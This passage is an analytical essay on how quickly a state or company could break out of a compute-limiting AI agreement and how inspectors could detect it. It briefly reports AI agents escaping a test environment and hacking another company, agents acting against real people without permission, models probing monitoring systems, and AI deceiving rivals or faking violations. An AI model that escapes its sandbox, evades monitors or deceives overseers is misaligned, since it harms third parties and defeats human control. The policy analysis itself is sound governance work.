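The worst case for inspectors is a method so efficient that the shortage of chips stops mattering. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A expects that open research will probably find a learning algorithm that can make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The rule is no use for a defector with such an algorithm, because it assumes that the smaller project must make up for its missing chips through its own research. Keeping the algorithm secret between the American and Chinese governments might not help much because, as another commenter pointed out, each could run it without the other's knowledge, and governments can probably hide more compute than anyone else can.

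### Beyond a tenfold change

The AI Futures Project's estimate is for a tenfold cut in compute. A covert project with a thirtieth of a company's chips is fairly close to that case, but an open breakout increases compute a hundredfold in 2033 and 10,000-fold in 2040.

Each tenfold increase may speed up research less than the one before, because a project with so many chips may run out of experiments worth doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four successive increases made research 5, 4, 3 and 2 times as fast. The total speed-up would be 120 instead of 625, and a breakout in 2040 would take three days instead of 14 hours. A falling benefit is at least as plausible as a constant one.

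The rule also describes a steady state, but a breakout is sudden. In the AI Futures Project's model, a tenfold cut in compute at first makes progress ten times slower. Progress then partly recovers, because the existing AI keeps its abilities and better software makes each new operation more productive. Conversely, a defector that suddenly moved a huge stock of chips to forbidden training would at first progress faster than the rule predicts. That might matter a great deal if the whole breakout lasted only days.

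The evidence for the exponent is also weak. One of its main inputs, how strongly software progress responds to more compute for experiments, comes from the project's poll of AI researchers. With median settings, the project's simulations give a slowdown by a factor of 5.2 to about 6, depending on how advanced AI is when the cut comes, and about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI automates coding. The results vary little within the model, but that is not evidence that the researchers' answers were right.

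### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time. The starting estimate for the open breakout is about a day, based on the United States in 2040 and Davidson's factor of five. The starting estimate for the covert project is 14 years.

| Input | Values tried | American breakout, 2040 | Covert project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work fixed in calendar time | 0 to 20% | 1 to 74 days | 14 to 11 years |
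| Leaked methods that work at small scale | none to a 30-fold gain | no comparable estimate | 14 years to 1 year |
| Compute exponent | 0.54 to 0.90 | 3.8 days to 4.5 hours | 6 to 22 years |
| Hidden stock | 400,000 to 5.6 million H100e | not relevant | 17 to 2 years |
| World compute in 2040 | 2,500 to 40,000 times the 2030 stock | 2.7 days to 10 hours | no direct effect |
| T0 | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 5 days | 14 to 70 years |
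| Whose compute T0 refers to | one company, or all research or national compute | 6 hours to 1 day | 14 to 62 years |

For an open breakout, the fixed share affects the estimate most, changing it about 70-fold. The exponent changes it about 20-fold, the growth of world compute sevenfold, T0 fivefold and the choice of comparison fourfold. Finding out which research steps cannot be sped up would therefore improve an estimate for 2040 more than refining the forecast of chip production.

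The factors rank very differently for a covert project. Leaked methods can shorten the time about 14-fold, and the size of the hidden stock can change it eightfold. T0 and the choice of comparison come next, followed by the exponent. The fixed share matters least, because a project that takes 14 years is limited mostly by how few chips it has. Stolen weights are hard to rank in the table, but a theft late enough in someone else's intelligence explosion would matter more than everything else in it.

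A covert project could also have both 5.6 million H100e and methods that made its chips three times as productive. It would then have slightly more effective compute than the leading company had before the deal, and would need less than a year instead of the 14 years in the starting estimate.

### If there is no intelligence explosion

All these calculations assume that an intelligence explosion is possible with the original stock of chips. It might not be if experiments are a tight enough bottleneck or if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

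*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI progress without an intelligence explosion. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. To test part of this, the paper compared AI systems of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. This supports the claim that larger training runs lengthen time horizons predictably. It is much weaker evidence about what happens to research when compute stops growing, because systems in the same family use much the same methods.

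If progress depends on growth in compute, a covert project with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stall, and multiplying one year by 14 would be far too optimistic for it. It could still copy whatever others published.

An open defector would get a one-time jump in capability that would not compound. At the fivefold annual growth projected in Plan A for the early 2030s, a hundredfold increase takes about three years, so a defector that put all of it into forbidden training at once might gain roughly three years of ordinary progress. A 10,000-fold increase would equal nearly six years. The defector would still need time to train the system, and some of the gain would go to catching up with what permitted systems could already do.

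More chips would speed up research for a while even if AI gave no help with it. Suppose software efficiency triples in a year, and each doubling of efficiency halves the pace of further improvement. If research effort scales with compute to the power 0.55, the best guess for the exponent, 10,000 times more compute raises research effort about 160-fold. Efficiency would then rise about 175-fold in the first year, equal to almost five years of tripling, but would only double in the second. This estimate is generous, because human researchers could hardly direct so many experiments.

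Davidson raises the opposite possibility, which his formula for bottlenecks allows, that the extra compute could cause an explosion that would otherwise never have happened. If AI research resembled American manufacturing, the limit on its pace, about six times today's, would rise in proportion to compute, reaching nearly 600 times today's pace with 100 times as many chips. In that case there is no T0 to put into the rule, and an agreement could create a danger that did not exist when it was signed, an explosion that took only weeks from start to finish.

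## From stronger AI to a decisive military or economic lead

Superintelligence is at first only a very capable program running in some data centres, and the defector's rivals still have their armies, factories and, in some cases, nuclear missiles. If 5% of the research needed fixed calendar time, an open breakout in 2040 would take 19 days to reach superintelligence. If the defector then took six months to turn its AI into power, those months would make up almost all of its total breakout time. Six months would add little to the total for a covert project that took 14 years to get the AI.

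The length of this second stage depends mainly on how much the defector has to build. An AI system can attack computer networks as soon as it exists. Drones take longer because they need factories, and an economy that could outproduce the rest of the world would take longer still because it needs factories that build more factories.

### Cyber operations

To attack a network, hackers find a weakness, get in, spread from machine to machine until they have control, and then steal or destroy what they came for. Crippling a country means doing this to thousands of networks at about the same time, because the first attacks alert the people defending the others.

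The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to test how much of this work AI can do alone. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a company network that would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second range, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10.

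Both networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them, the model started with access, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with encrypted traffic, automated protection on each machine and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may be the fastest run.

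Attacking 10,000 such networks at $168 each would cost about $1.7 million. A defector with a large stock of chips would not have to wait for compute. The median run used 73 million tokens, and OpenAI's chips can generate 10 trillion tokens a day, which by a rough count would be enough for more than 100,000 attacks a day.

Real targets differ from the range in several ways:

- Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to notice the intruder and throw it out.
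- The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.
- The models only had to recover the scrambled password of one administrator. They did not have to shut anything down or keep it shut.

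The testers also switched off the models' safeguards, but a defector would do the same. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns more generally that tests in artificial environments give a limited picture of real use. But the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, but that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

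The slowest step is probably keeping the rival's systems out of action. An attacker may compromise a network in hours, but its owners can disconnect it, restore it from backups and fix the weakness. Haigh wants organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, and they can use AI to help. None of these tests measures how long one state could keep another's power grid or command systems disabled.

A lead in cyber operations may not last long either. In July 2026 AISI found that open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Members of a compute agreement might take longer to catch up with a defector, because they would have to break the agreement's limits too. Even so, a defector would be wise to use a successful cyberattack to gain a more lasting advantage, for example by stealing its rivals' AI or cutting their governments off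 from their armed forces.

### Intelligence, planning and persuasion

Stronger AI could also help a state outwit its rivals. It could analyze satellite images and intercepted messages, work out what the other side intended and plan a campaign against it. The analysis and planning might take minutes, but a commander would then have to trust the plan and troops would have to carry it out. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers to help a great deal, but think human brains and institutional timetables will still slow down good decisions.

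A defector could avoid that delay by letting the AI command its forces directly, but it would then depend on a system it had built quickly and barely tested. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission, and a general who knew of this might prefer to accept the delay.

Persuasion could weaken a rival from inside. A defector might convince foreign officials that a warning from inspectors was a false alarm, or turn voters against retaliation. In December 2025, AISI published large-scale experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. But changing opinions in an experiment is much easier than changing a government's policy. The defector has to reach the right people, get them to listen and wait for them to act. Persuasion could work quickly enough if the defector only needs to confuse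 a few officials for a week, but if it needs a different government, the next election may be years away.

The AI Futures Project proposes limits on how persuasive AI may be under Plan A, but has not worked out how a rule would distinguish teaching people from persuading them. It also imagines the world spending $100 trillion on defences against biological, cyber and persuasive attacks in the mid-2030s. If governments spent anything like that, a defector's rivals would be much better protected than they are today.

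### New weapons

A military has to design, test and manufacture a new weapon, then train troops to use it. AI would speed up design the most. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of the last century happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission about 200 days before the first atomic test, and the Manhattan Project takes three months instead of three years to produce the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

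They use the example to show how little time people would have to make decisions. Most of the Manhattan Project's money, though, went into plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and smarter physicists could not have built those plants ten times as fast. Suppose half of a three-year project is research, which AI speeds up tenfold, and half is construction at the usual pace. The project would then take about 20 months, and even infinitely fast research would save only about two more.

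A defector can save time by choosing weapons its factories can already make. It could write better software for the missiles and aircraft it owns, or convert car and electronics plants to make drones. It could also build new plants before its AI was ready, though other countries might ask what they were for.

Testing is harder to avoid. A state can fly drones over its own desert, but it can't practise destroying another country's actual air defences. Simulations help only if the data on those defences are accurate.

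An agreement could ban AI-designed weapons as well as dangerous AI research. The AI Futures Project is undecided about whether it should. If the agreement allowed these weapons, the arms race could destroy the planet. But if it banned them, a defector might gain a military advantage by developing them in secret, and its first new weapon would be more useful because its rivals would have nothing similar.

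### Nuclear forces

A nuclear state that loses its power grid and its air force can still destroy its attacker's cities. Such states keep missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that some will survive a surprise attack. A defector's advantage is not decisive unless it can neutralize these forces.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways AI might overcome them. New sensors could reveal where submarines are. AI might locate every mobile launcher, and a much better missile defence could stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Elaborate AI-made deceptions might also leave a government unsure whether it was under attack.

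An invented example shows how well these would have to work. Suppose a rival has 500 warheads. The defector destroys 95% of them on the ground or at sea, and its defences stop 90% of the rest. On average, two or three warheads still get through, and the chance that none does is only 8%. If the defector could destroy 99% and stop 99% of the rest, that chance would rise to 95%, leaving a 5% risk of losing at least one city.

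Many warheads would survive or be destroyed together, although the calculation treats each one separately. If the attacker missed one submarine, all the warheads aboard would survive, and sensors that couldn't detect one quiet submarine would probably miss others of the same design. The defector would need great confidence in equipment it had never used in war. Its rival could meanwhile add decoys, build more launchers or decide to fire as soon as it detected an attack.

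Most of these methods also need a lot of hardware, such as sensors across the oceans and hundreds or thousands of interceptors. Hendrycks and colleagues give no timetable for building and deploying it. This would probably take years with today's industry, though a defector with a much larger robot workforce might do it faster. Cyberattacks on the systems that carry launch orders would need less hardware, but the attacker could not be sure they had worked until the target tried to launch its missiles and failed.

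Nuclear weapons are better at deterring an invasion than at deterring economic growth. A defector could spend several years building robots and factories without attacking its rivals' missiles. Its rivals would have to decide whether to threaten nuclear war over factories that had not yet harmed anyone. By the time the factories were making missile interceptors, the threat might no longer deter the defector.

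### Robots and factories

In an industrial explosion, AI and robots replace human workers, so machines can build more machines without waiting for the human workforce to grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued in 2025 that an intelligence explosion would probably lead to one. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They also discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week, and the limits on natural resources that might prevent it.

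The most detailed calculation comes from Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, and the technical series behind it. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all the work people do, at a competitive cost, but makes no other technical advance. He then works out how fast an economy could copy itself:

1. American government tables for 2017 record what about 400 industries buy from one another. Other data show how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out.
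2. Robots and computers replace the workers. A robot costs $30,000 in the central case and earns this back in six weeks if it works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour.
3. The economy puts everything it can spare into new capacity, and the calculation finds the mix of industries that grows fastest.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives a growth rate of about 0.56 a year if equipment is used as much as it is today, so output would double every 15 months. If factories ran almost continuously, output would double every 10 or 11 months. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive would lengthen the 15-month doubling time only to just over two years.

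These rates apply to an economy already organised to grow. The American economy produces a lot of health care and retail services but far too few machine tools to grow that fast. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift to such an economy while holding people's consumption at its current level. Energy is the slowest important industry to expand, because it is already large and power stations need so much equipment. Energy output first doubles in 4.3 years at today's rate of equipment use, or in 2.4 years if all equipment runs day and night. The second doubling takes less than two years in both cases.

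Construction delays also slow growth. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capacity takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, even with equipment running day and night. Reinvesting more than about 70% brings almost no further gain because the factories that make machines can't expand quickly enough. A defector therefore can't avoid the early delay just by cutting its citizens' consumption to invest more.

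Better production methods could make later growth faster. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers removing offices, drivers' cabs and other things that only human workers need, and using cheaper machines that wear out sooner. It also considers reviving old methods. A 1947 steel mill needs far more workers than a modern one but less machinery, which makes it the better choice when robots are cheap. With such changes, the economy could double every four to eight months.

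A NASA engineering study from the early 1980s gives some support to the one-year figure. It proposed a 100-ton lunar factory that would build a copy of itself in a year, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Both figures are calculations, and nobody has built the factory to test NASA's.

Actual robot production is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that it doubles about every three years, averaged across all types. Output can't rise much faster until new factories open. Current suppliers of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, could support only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is 30 times current humanoid output, but Binder's model has more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

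### What could slow the growth

Several readers of Binder's series thought chips, rather than robots or power, would hold growth back. Factories for the most advanced chips take years to build and depend on very complex equipment. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs and that higher spending could make up for long delays, but acknowledged that he had not studied the industry in detail.

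The objection is stronger under a compute-limiting agreement, because a defector may start with few chips and no legal way to buy more. Binder's central assumption implies that one H100e roughly matches a human brain. If so, a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e running day and night could control robots doing the work of about 6 million people working ordinary hours, but that would leave no chips for AI research. The true number could be far higher or lower, because estimates of the brain's computing power vary by a factor of 10,000.

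Raw materials would slow growth less. Metals are plentiful enough, although ores would get poorer. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's recoverable oil, and burning coal instead would severely damage the climate. Switching to solar and nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

The largest uncertainty is whether AI will be able to do all the work. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder about the series. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This is fair, since the model assumes full automation. This assumption is less of a problem for estimating breakout time, because that question already assumes the defector has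 superintelligence.

### Overtaking a rival ten times larger

Suppose a defector's industrial output is a tenth of its rival's, and the rival does not grow. The defector would catch up after about 3.3 doublings (2^3.3 ≈ 10). If it had started level with its rival, the same number of doublings would give it ten times the rival's output.

The table shows how long this would take. The first two rows use Binder's model until energy output has grown eightfold, and his fastest growth rate after that. The third uses his estimate of how long a fourfold increase takes, then assumes a doubling every 20 months, his figure for an economy that reinvests half its output.

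| Starting point and speed | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|
| Today's economy, equipment used as it is now | 8 years |
| Today's economy, equipment running day and night | 5 years |
| The same, with six-month construction delays and half of output reinvested | 9 years |
| Economy already rebuilt for growth, doubling once a year | 3.3 years |
| Rebuilt economy with better methods, doubling every 4 to 8 months | 13 to 27 months |
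| Doubling every week | just over 3 weeks |

A defector that broke out of Plan A in 2040 might start near the fourth or fifth row. Davidson expects the plan's participants to have billions of robots by then, so much of the slow rebuilding would be over. But the defector's rivals would have billions too, and could use them to grow just as fast.

If both economies double once a year and the small one starts a year earlier, it goes from a tenth of its rival's size to a fifth and stays there. Binder calculates that a two-year head start gives a country four times the production it would otherwise have had, which would still leave the small economy well behind. To catch up, it needs a head start of 3.3 years at one doubling a year, or 13 to 27 months at the faster rates. A head start of under a month would be enough only if output doubled every week.

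A defector can get a military lead before it catches up economically. If it spent half its output on weapons while a rival ten times larger spent 3%, it would be buying more weapons. But this would leave less to invest in factories and slow its growth, and the rival could respond by raising its own military spending.

Industry is also difficult to hide. A covert project can put chips in an ordinary building, but new steelworks, power stations and robot factories are visible from space. The industrial route is therefore available mainly to a defector that no longer needs secrecy. An agreement might try to limit robots as well as chips, but the AI Futures Project points out that robots have no obvious common measure like operations per second for chips.

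China would probably benefit more than the United States from an industrial contest. Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that if Plan A collapsed, China could well end up dominant because of its industrial advantage. He and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to build the AI but win the industrial one. A breakout time calculated only from American and Chinese chip stocks would not account for China's industrial advantage.

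### Would a lead of weeks be enough?

Bostrom's case for a fast victory is mainly about timing. If the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time, so the first will be the only one with superintelligence for a while. Davidson expects such a lead could be enough for a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

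The comparison is good evidence that a small force can defeat an empire, but it only weakly supports the claim that it can do so quickly. Hernán Cortés took more than two years to conquer the Aztec capital, even with the help of many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are prominent defenders of the opposite view. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. The economists Jones and Tonetti model a related limit. When AI automates most tasks, the tasks that people still do become "weak links" that hold back everything else. In their model, the acceleration from automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. These figures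 are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation.

Binder responds to each point. He argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, those freed from the other nineteen can do it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He also expects businesses to take on AI workers more the way they hire skilled employees than the way they adopted cars or trains. Even if adoption is slow, he thinks it would delay the explosion by a few years at most, which matters little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

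A few years might decide whether a defector wins or its rivals have time to catch up. But a government that has just broken an international agreement would push its armed forces and chosen factories to adopt AI much faster than a bank or hospital would. It would need to change only the parts of the economy that make weapons, power and machines, and it could order them to accept risks that a private firm would refuse.

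Supporters of the fast view can also argue that the routes work together. A cyberattack might paralyse rivals long enough for the defector to build drones, and drones might protect the factories that later make a missile defence. Each advantage would have to last until the next was ready. If a cyber lead lasted four to seven months, it would end before output had grown tenfold, which takes 13 months even at the fastest of Binder's rates. The defector would need another way to hold back its rivals for at least six months, unless superintelligence could speed up industry well beyond his estimates.

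A short intelligence explosion may also help the defector's rivals. In 2040, China would take only about half a day longer than the United States to reach superintelligence under Davidson's assumptions, or less than a day longer if 5% of the research took a fixed amount of calendar time. If the United States defected, China could follow within weeks of finding out, if it still had its chips and was willing to take the risk. The American lead would then come almost entirely from the time China took to find out and decide. This helps deterrence in one sense, but two hurried projects would be more likely than one to lose control of their AI.

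A lead of weeks would probably be decisive only if the defector used it to stop others from catching up. That would be harder if a rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, since the defector could not safely bomb its data centres or occupy its territory.

### How a company's route differs

A company with superintelligence has its staff, its money and whatever its chips can do, but it has no army. Its government can also seize the AI. Binder notes that the United States restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the model's hacking abilities. The restriction was temporary, but it shows that a government can act quickly when it is worried about a commercial model.

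A company could try to gain power through markets by selling AI labour more cheaply than anyone else, buying factories with the profits and staffing them with robots. This is slow for anyone starting small. A company producing $100 billion a year would need to double its output about eight times to match an American economy of about $30 trillion. That would take about eight years at one doubling a year, or roughly three to five and a half at the faster rates. Competitors, tax collectors and regulators would also see the company growing, and all of them could take some of its gains.

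Working with its government would be quicker. The company could supply AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies in return for protection and electricity. The state would then hold the decisive advantage, at least formally. But if only the company understood the AI, or if it had secretly trained the AI to obey its executives, the company might also control the state's weapons.

If the company acted against its government, it would have to survive the first few days, long before any new factory opened, by relying on cyberattacks, deception and copies of its AI outside the country. If it succeeded, it would control the state's army and nuclear weapons, which it could hardly have built on its own. If it failed, the government would probably end up with the company's AI.

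This difference between states and companies might shrink as robots replaced people. Binder argues that an automated economy would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers, so rulers would depend less on their citizens' cooperation. A company would likewise need fewer people to agree to a coup, and fewer people could report it. The danger would be greatest if a government had already automated its armed forces with the company's AI.

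## How long the other parties need to notice and respond

The kind of defection mostly determines how long the other parties have to detect it, decide what to do and act. A covert project would probably need to stay hidden for years to gain a decisive advantage, while an open breakout under Plan A might need only days or weeks.

### What inspectors could see

Inspectors have to check that declared chips are doing what their owners claim, and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of evidence:

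- Security features built into the chips could record what each chip has done.
- Devices on the network cables could intercept the data that chips exchange, and inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure a site's power use, among other things, to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done there.
- Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations.
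- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies could use spies, hacking and intercepted communications.

Baker and colleagues think any one of these six layers could verify compliance if states developed it fully, so a defector might have to get past all six. But the three technical layers need much more research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get around them. States could start using the other three fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

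Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology for Plan A's licensed data centres would take one or two years to get ready. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo recorded in July 2026, estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

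Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That focus suits covert projects, but an open breakout could do the same computation almost at once. Under Plan A, the United States' chips in 2033 could do in under two seconds what 3,000 H100s would do in three months. Monitors would have to raise the alarm within hours, because a month-end review would come too late.

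### Finding a hidden project

A defector could hide a project by training a model across many small sites connected over the internet, since Scher and colleagues' draft agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. The draft bans such training, but anyone caught with one site could deny that it belonged to a network.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks and a revised draft of the rules that also limits the memory at an unmonitored site to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. This limit nearly doubles the cost of training a leading model in secret and requires five times as many sites. The defector would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI concludes that lasting secrecy is "highly unlikely", but doesn't give a probability.

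A secret project is harder to hide when more people know about it. Suppose 1,000 people know enough to expose a project, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that nobody talks is 37% over one year and 5% over three. A state could lower the risk of exposure by frightening its technicians or telling them very little.

A defector could also use a single site, which would need fewer people than maintaining thousands of sites, but inspectors who found it would find the whole project. In Plan A's covert branch, China hides its chips beneath a hydroelectric power station.

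The project would still have to stay hidden until it finished, which would take about 14 years in the central estimate. If the others have a 10% chance of finding it each year, it has a 23% chance of staying hidden that long, and if they have a 20% chance each year, it has a 4% chance. A reader of Plan A thought that espionage would be more than 70% likely to uncover a covert project, at least in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. A 70% chance over ten years is equivalent to about 11% a year. The reader also believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a long project would have to keep obtaining new chips, which would give the others more chances to catch it.

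A faster project is much more dangerous. With 5.6 million H100e, the top of the estimated range, a project would need about two years, and it would have an 81% chance of staying hidden that long if the annual risk of discovery were 10%. A larger stock should be easier to find, but leaked methods could speed up a small project without making it more visible.

Some responses also require stronger evidence than others. The AI Futures Project's estimate of what China could hide, quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes only that the United States gets no "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, so American officials might still have strong suspicions for years. They could use that time to demand inspections and look for proof, and could impose sanctions on much weaker evidence than they would want before bombing a site.

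### Detecting an open breakout within days

A state that starts its breakout by expelling inspectors alerts the other parties, so a clever defector would let the inspectors stay and deceive them for as long as possible.

Occasional audits would be of little use because, as Kokotajlo points out, a company audited once a month could start forbidden work as soon as the auditors left. A small team of auditors might also fail to recognise dangerous training if the company described it as harmless alignment research. Under Plan A, research data centres would publish logs of their work as it happened, for rival companies, academics and foreign governments to read. Rival companies would have the expertise to spot a violation and a commercial reason to report it.

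The public logs would not cover data centres that serve customers, because people want their conversations with AI to stay private. Inspectors would need another way to check that these sites were really serving customers.

Davidson is less optimistic. He points out that a defector could use millions of expert-level AI systems to search the monitoring equipment for weaknesses. He proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse this work, but acknowledges that people need to look for the same weaknesses to fix them. A defector that could retrain its own models might be able to remove the refusal anyway. In his Forethought essay, he warns that even a few days might be too long, because by then the explosion could be over or the defector could have copied its results elsewhere.

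A recent accident suggests that noticing a violation within a few days would be fast. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. This was a week after the attack ended, even though OpenAI had full access to its own systems. Inspectors watching for violations might be faster, but people would be trying to mislead them. A week is about half the time an open breakout would take in 2033 under Davidson's assumptions.

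If AI progress depends more heavily on compute, inspectors have longer to find hidden chips but less time to stop the misuse of declared ones. Kokotajlo argues that AI is easier to govern in this case because hidden projects will be slow. However, an open breakout under Plan A would be faster. At the low end of the AI Futures Project's range for how much compute matters, a covert project needs 6 years and an open breakout in 2033 needs 30 days. At the high end, the covert project needs 22 years and the open breakout needs 6 days.

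### Would the others retaliate?

Plan A's last resort is mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). Davidson worries more about whether governments would choose to carry it out than about whether they could.

He thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is discouraging. Fear of a Russian counterattack deters the United States from launching a nuclear attack on Russia. Under MACD, an attack on data centres is the punishment for breaking the deal. If China destroyed American data centres in response to a violation, the United States would destroy Chinese ones, and fear of this discourages China from punishing the violation.

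If the United States defects, China can either carry out its threat, and both countries lose their data centres, or keep its own data centres and race. Retaliation would immediately hurt Chinese citizens and companies. It might not let China catch up, because the United States would already be ahead, could copy its AI somewhere safe and would have far more chips in reserve. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and would expect to lose its own factories and robots. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger lobbying against destruction on this scale.

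A simple rule shows what would tip the decision. A government should retaliate if:

Δp × L > D

Here Δp is how much retaliation lowers the probability of disaster compared with racing, L is how bad the disaster would be, and D is how much harm retaliating would do to the retaliator. Suppose Chinese leaders think that American domination, or AI that nobody can control, would be ten times as bad as losing their data centres and factories. They should retaliate if doing so lowers the probability of disaster by more than 10 percentage points. On the first day of an American breakout, retaliation might lower the probability from 60% to 20%. Once the Americans had copied their AI elsewhere, retaliation might lower it only to 55%, and racing would look better.

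These numbers are invented, but the delay would weaken the case for retaliation whatever the numbers were. D would also grow over the years as the economy came to depend on AI. Davidson concludes that MACD works only if both countries remain strongly convinced that a fast intelligence explosion is unacceptably likely to end in AI taking control. He doubts that this conviction would survive changes of president and public mood.

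Kokotajlo agrees that the costs are "definitely huge" but thinks they should be. He wants retaliation to be bad enough that nobody would use it over a tariff, but still better than complete subjugation. He imagines a Chinese company developing AI that keeps learning on the job, which might undermine existing safety techniques. If the Chinese regulator allowed this, the United States might respond with tariffs or a snub over the Olympics. It would destroy the data centres only if it were far more frightened.

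Kokotajlo also describes a case in which the threat fails. A new American president who favours AI announces, after some real progress on alignment, that American companies will build superintelligence. Other governments have doubts but think it will probably be fine, so they are "too chicken" to wreck their economies over it. Kokotajlo accepts that they might be wrong, but he still prefers this to the current race because people would have had several years to study the technology and criticise the safety case. He thinks other countries would retaliate if they expected the United States to use the AI to conquer them.

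This answer is reasonable for a dispute that everyone can see coming, but less so for a secret breakout, when officials might have only a few days to judge disputed technical evidence. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous, and they would be more likely to make mistakes in a hurry.

Davidson's nuclear comparison also leaves out a reason to retaliate. A country that destroys a training run before it finishes may prevent the disaster it fears, whereas a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack can't save its cities by firing back. In this respect, MACD is more credible than nuclear retaliation, provided the defector has not yet copied its work.

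### Automatic retaliation and false alarms

Davidson suggests that as the stock of compute grows, governments could prevent hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. A defector could then no longer hope that its rival would choose to race instead of bombing.

The system would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose it wrongly detects a violation on one day in 10,000. Over ten years, it would have a 31% chance of attacking an innocent country, which would presumably strike back. To keep this chance below 1%, it could make a mistake on no more than about one day in 360,000, and nobody could test it for long enough to be sure of that.

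Many alarms could be false even if the system caught every real violation. If there were a 5% chance of a real violation each year and the system raised a false alarm on one day in 10,000, about two in five alarms would be false. A terrorist group, or an AI system trying to make the two countries fight, might also fake a violation.

Human judgement has prevented this kind of mistake before. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system signalled incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A system that acts without waiting for human judgement would lack this protection.

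Automating a pause would be much safer. If the monitoring system detected a violation, it could withhold the encrypted messages that Plan A's chips need to keep working. The chips would stop, and the messages could start again if the alarm was false. The accused country would lose some days of computing instead of its data centres. If its chips kept running without the messages, that would be strong evidence that the country had tampered with the chips.

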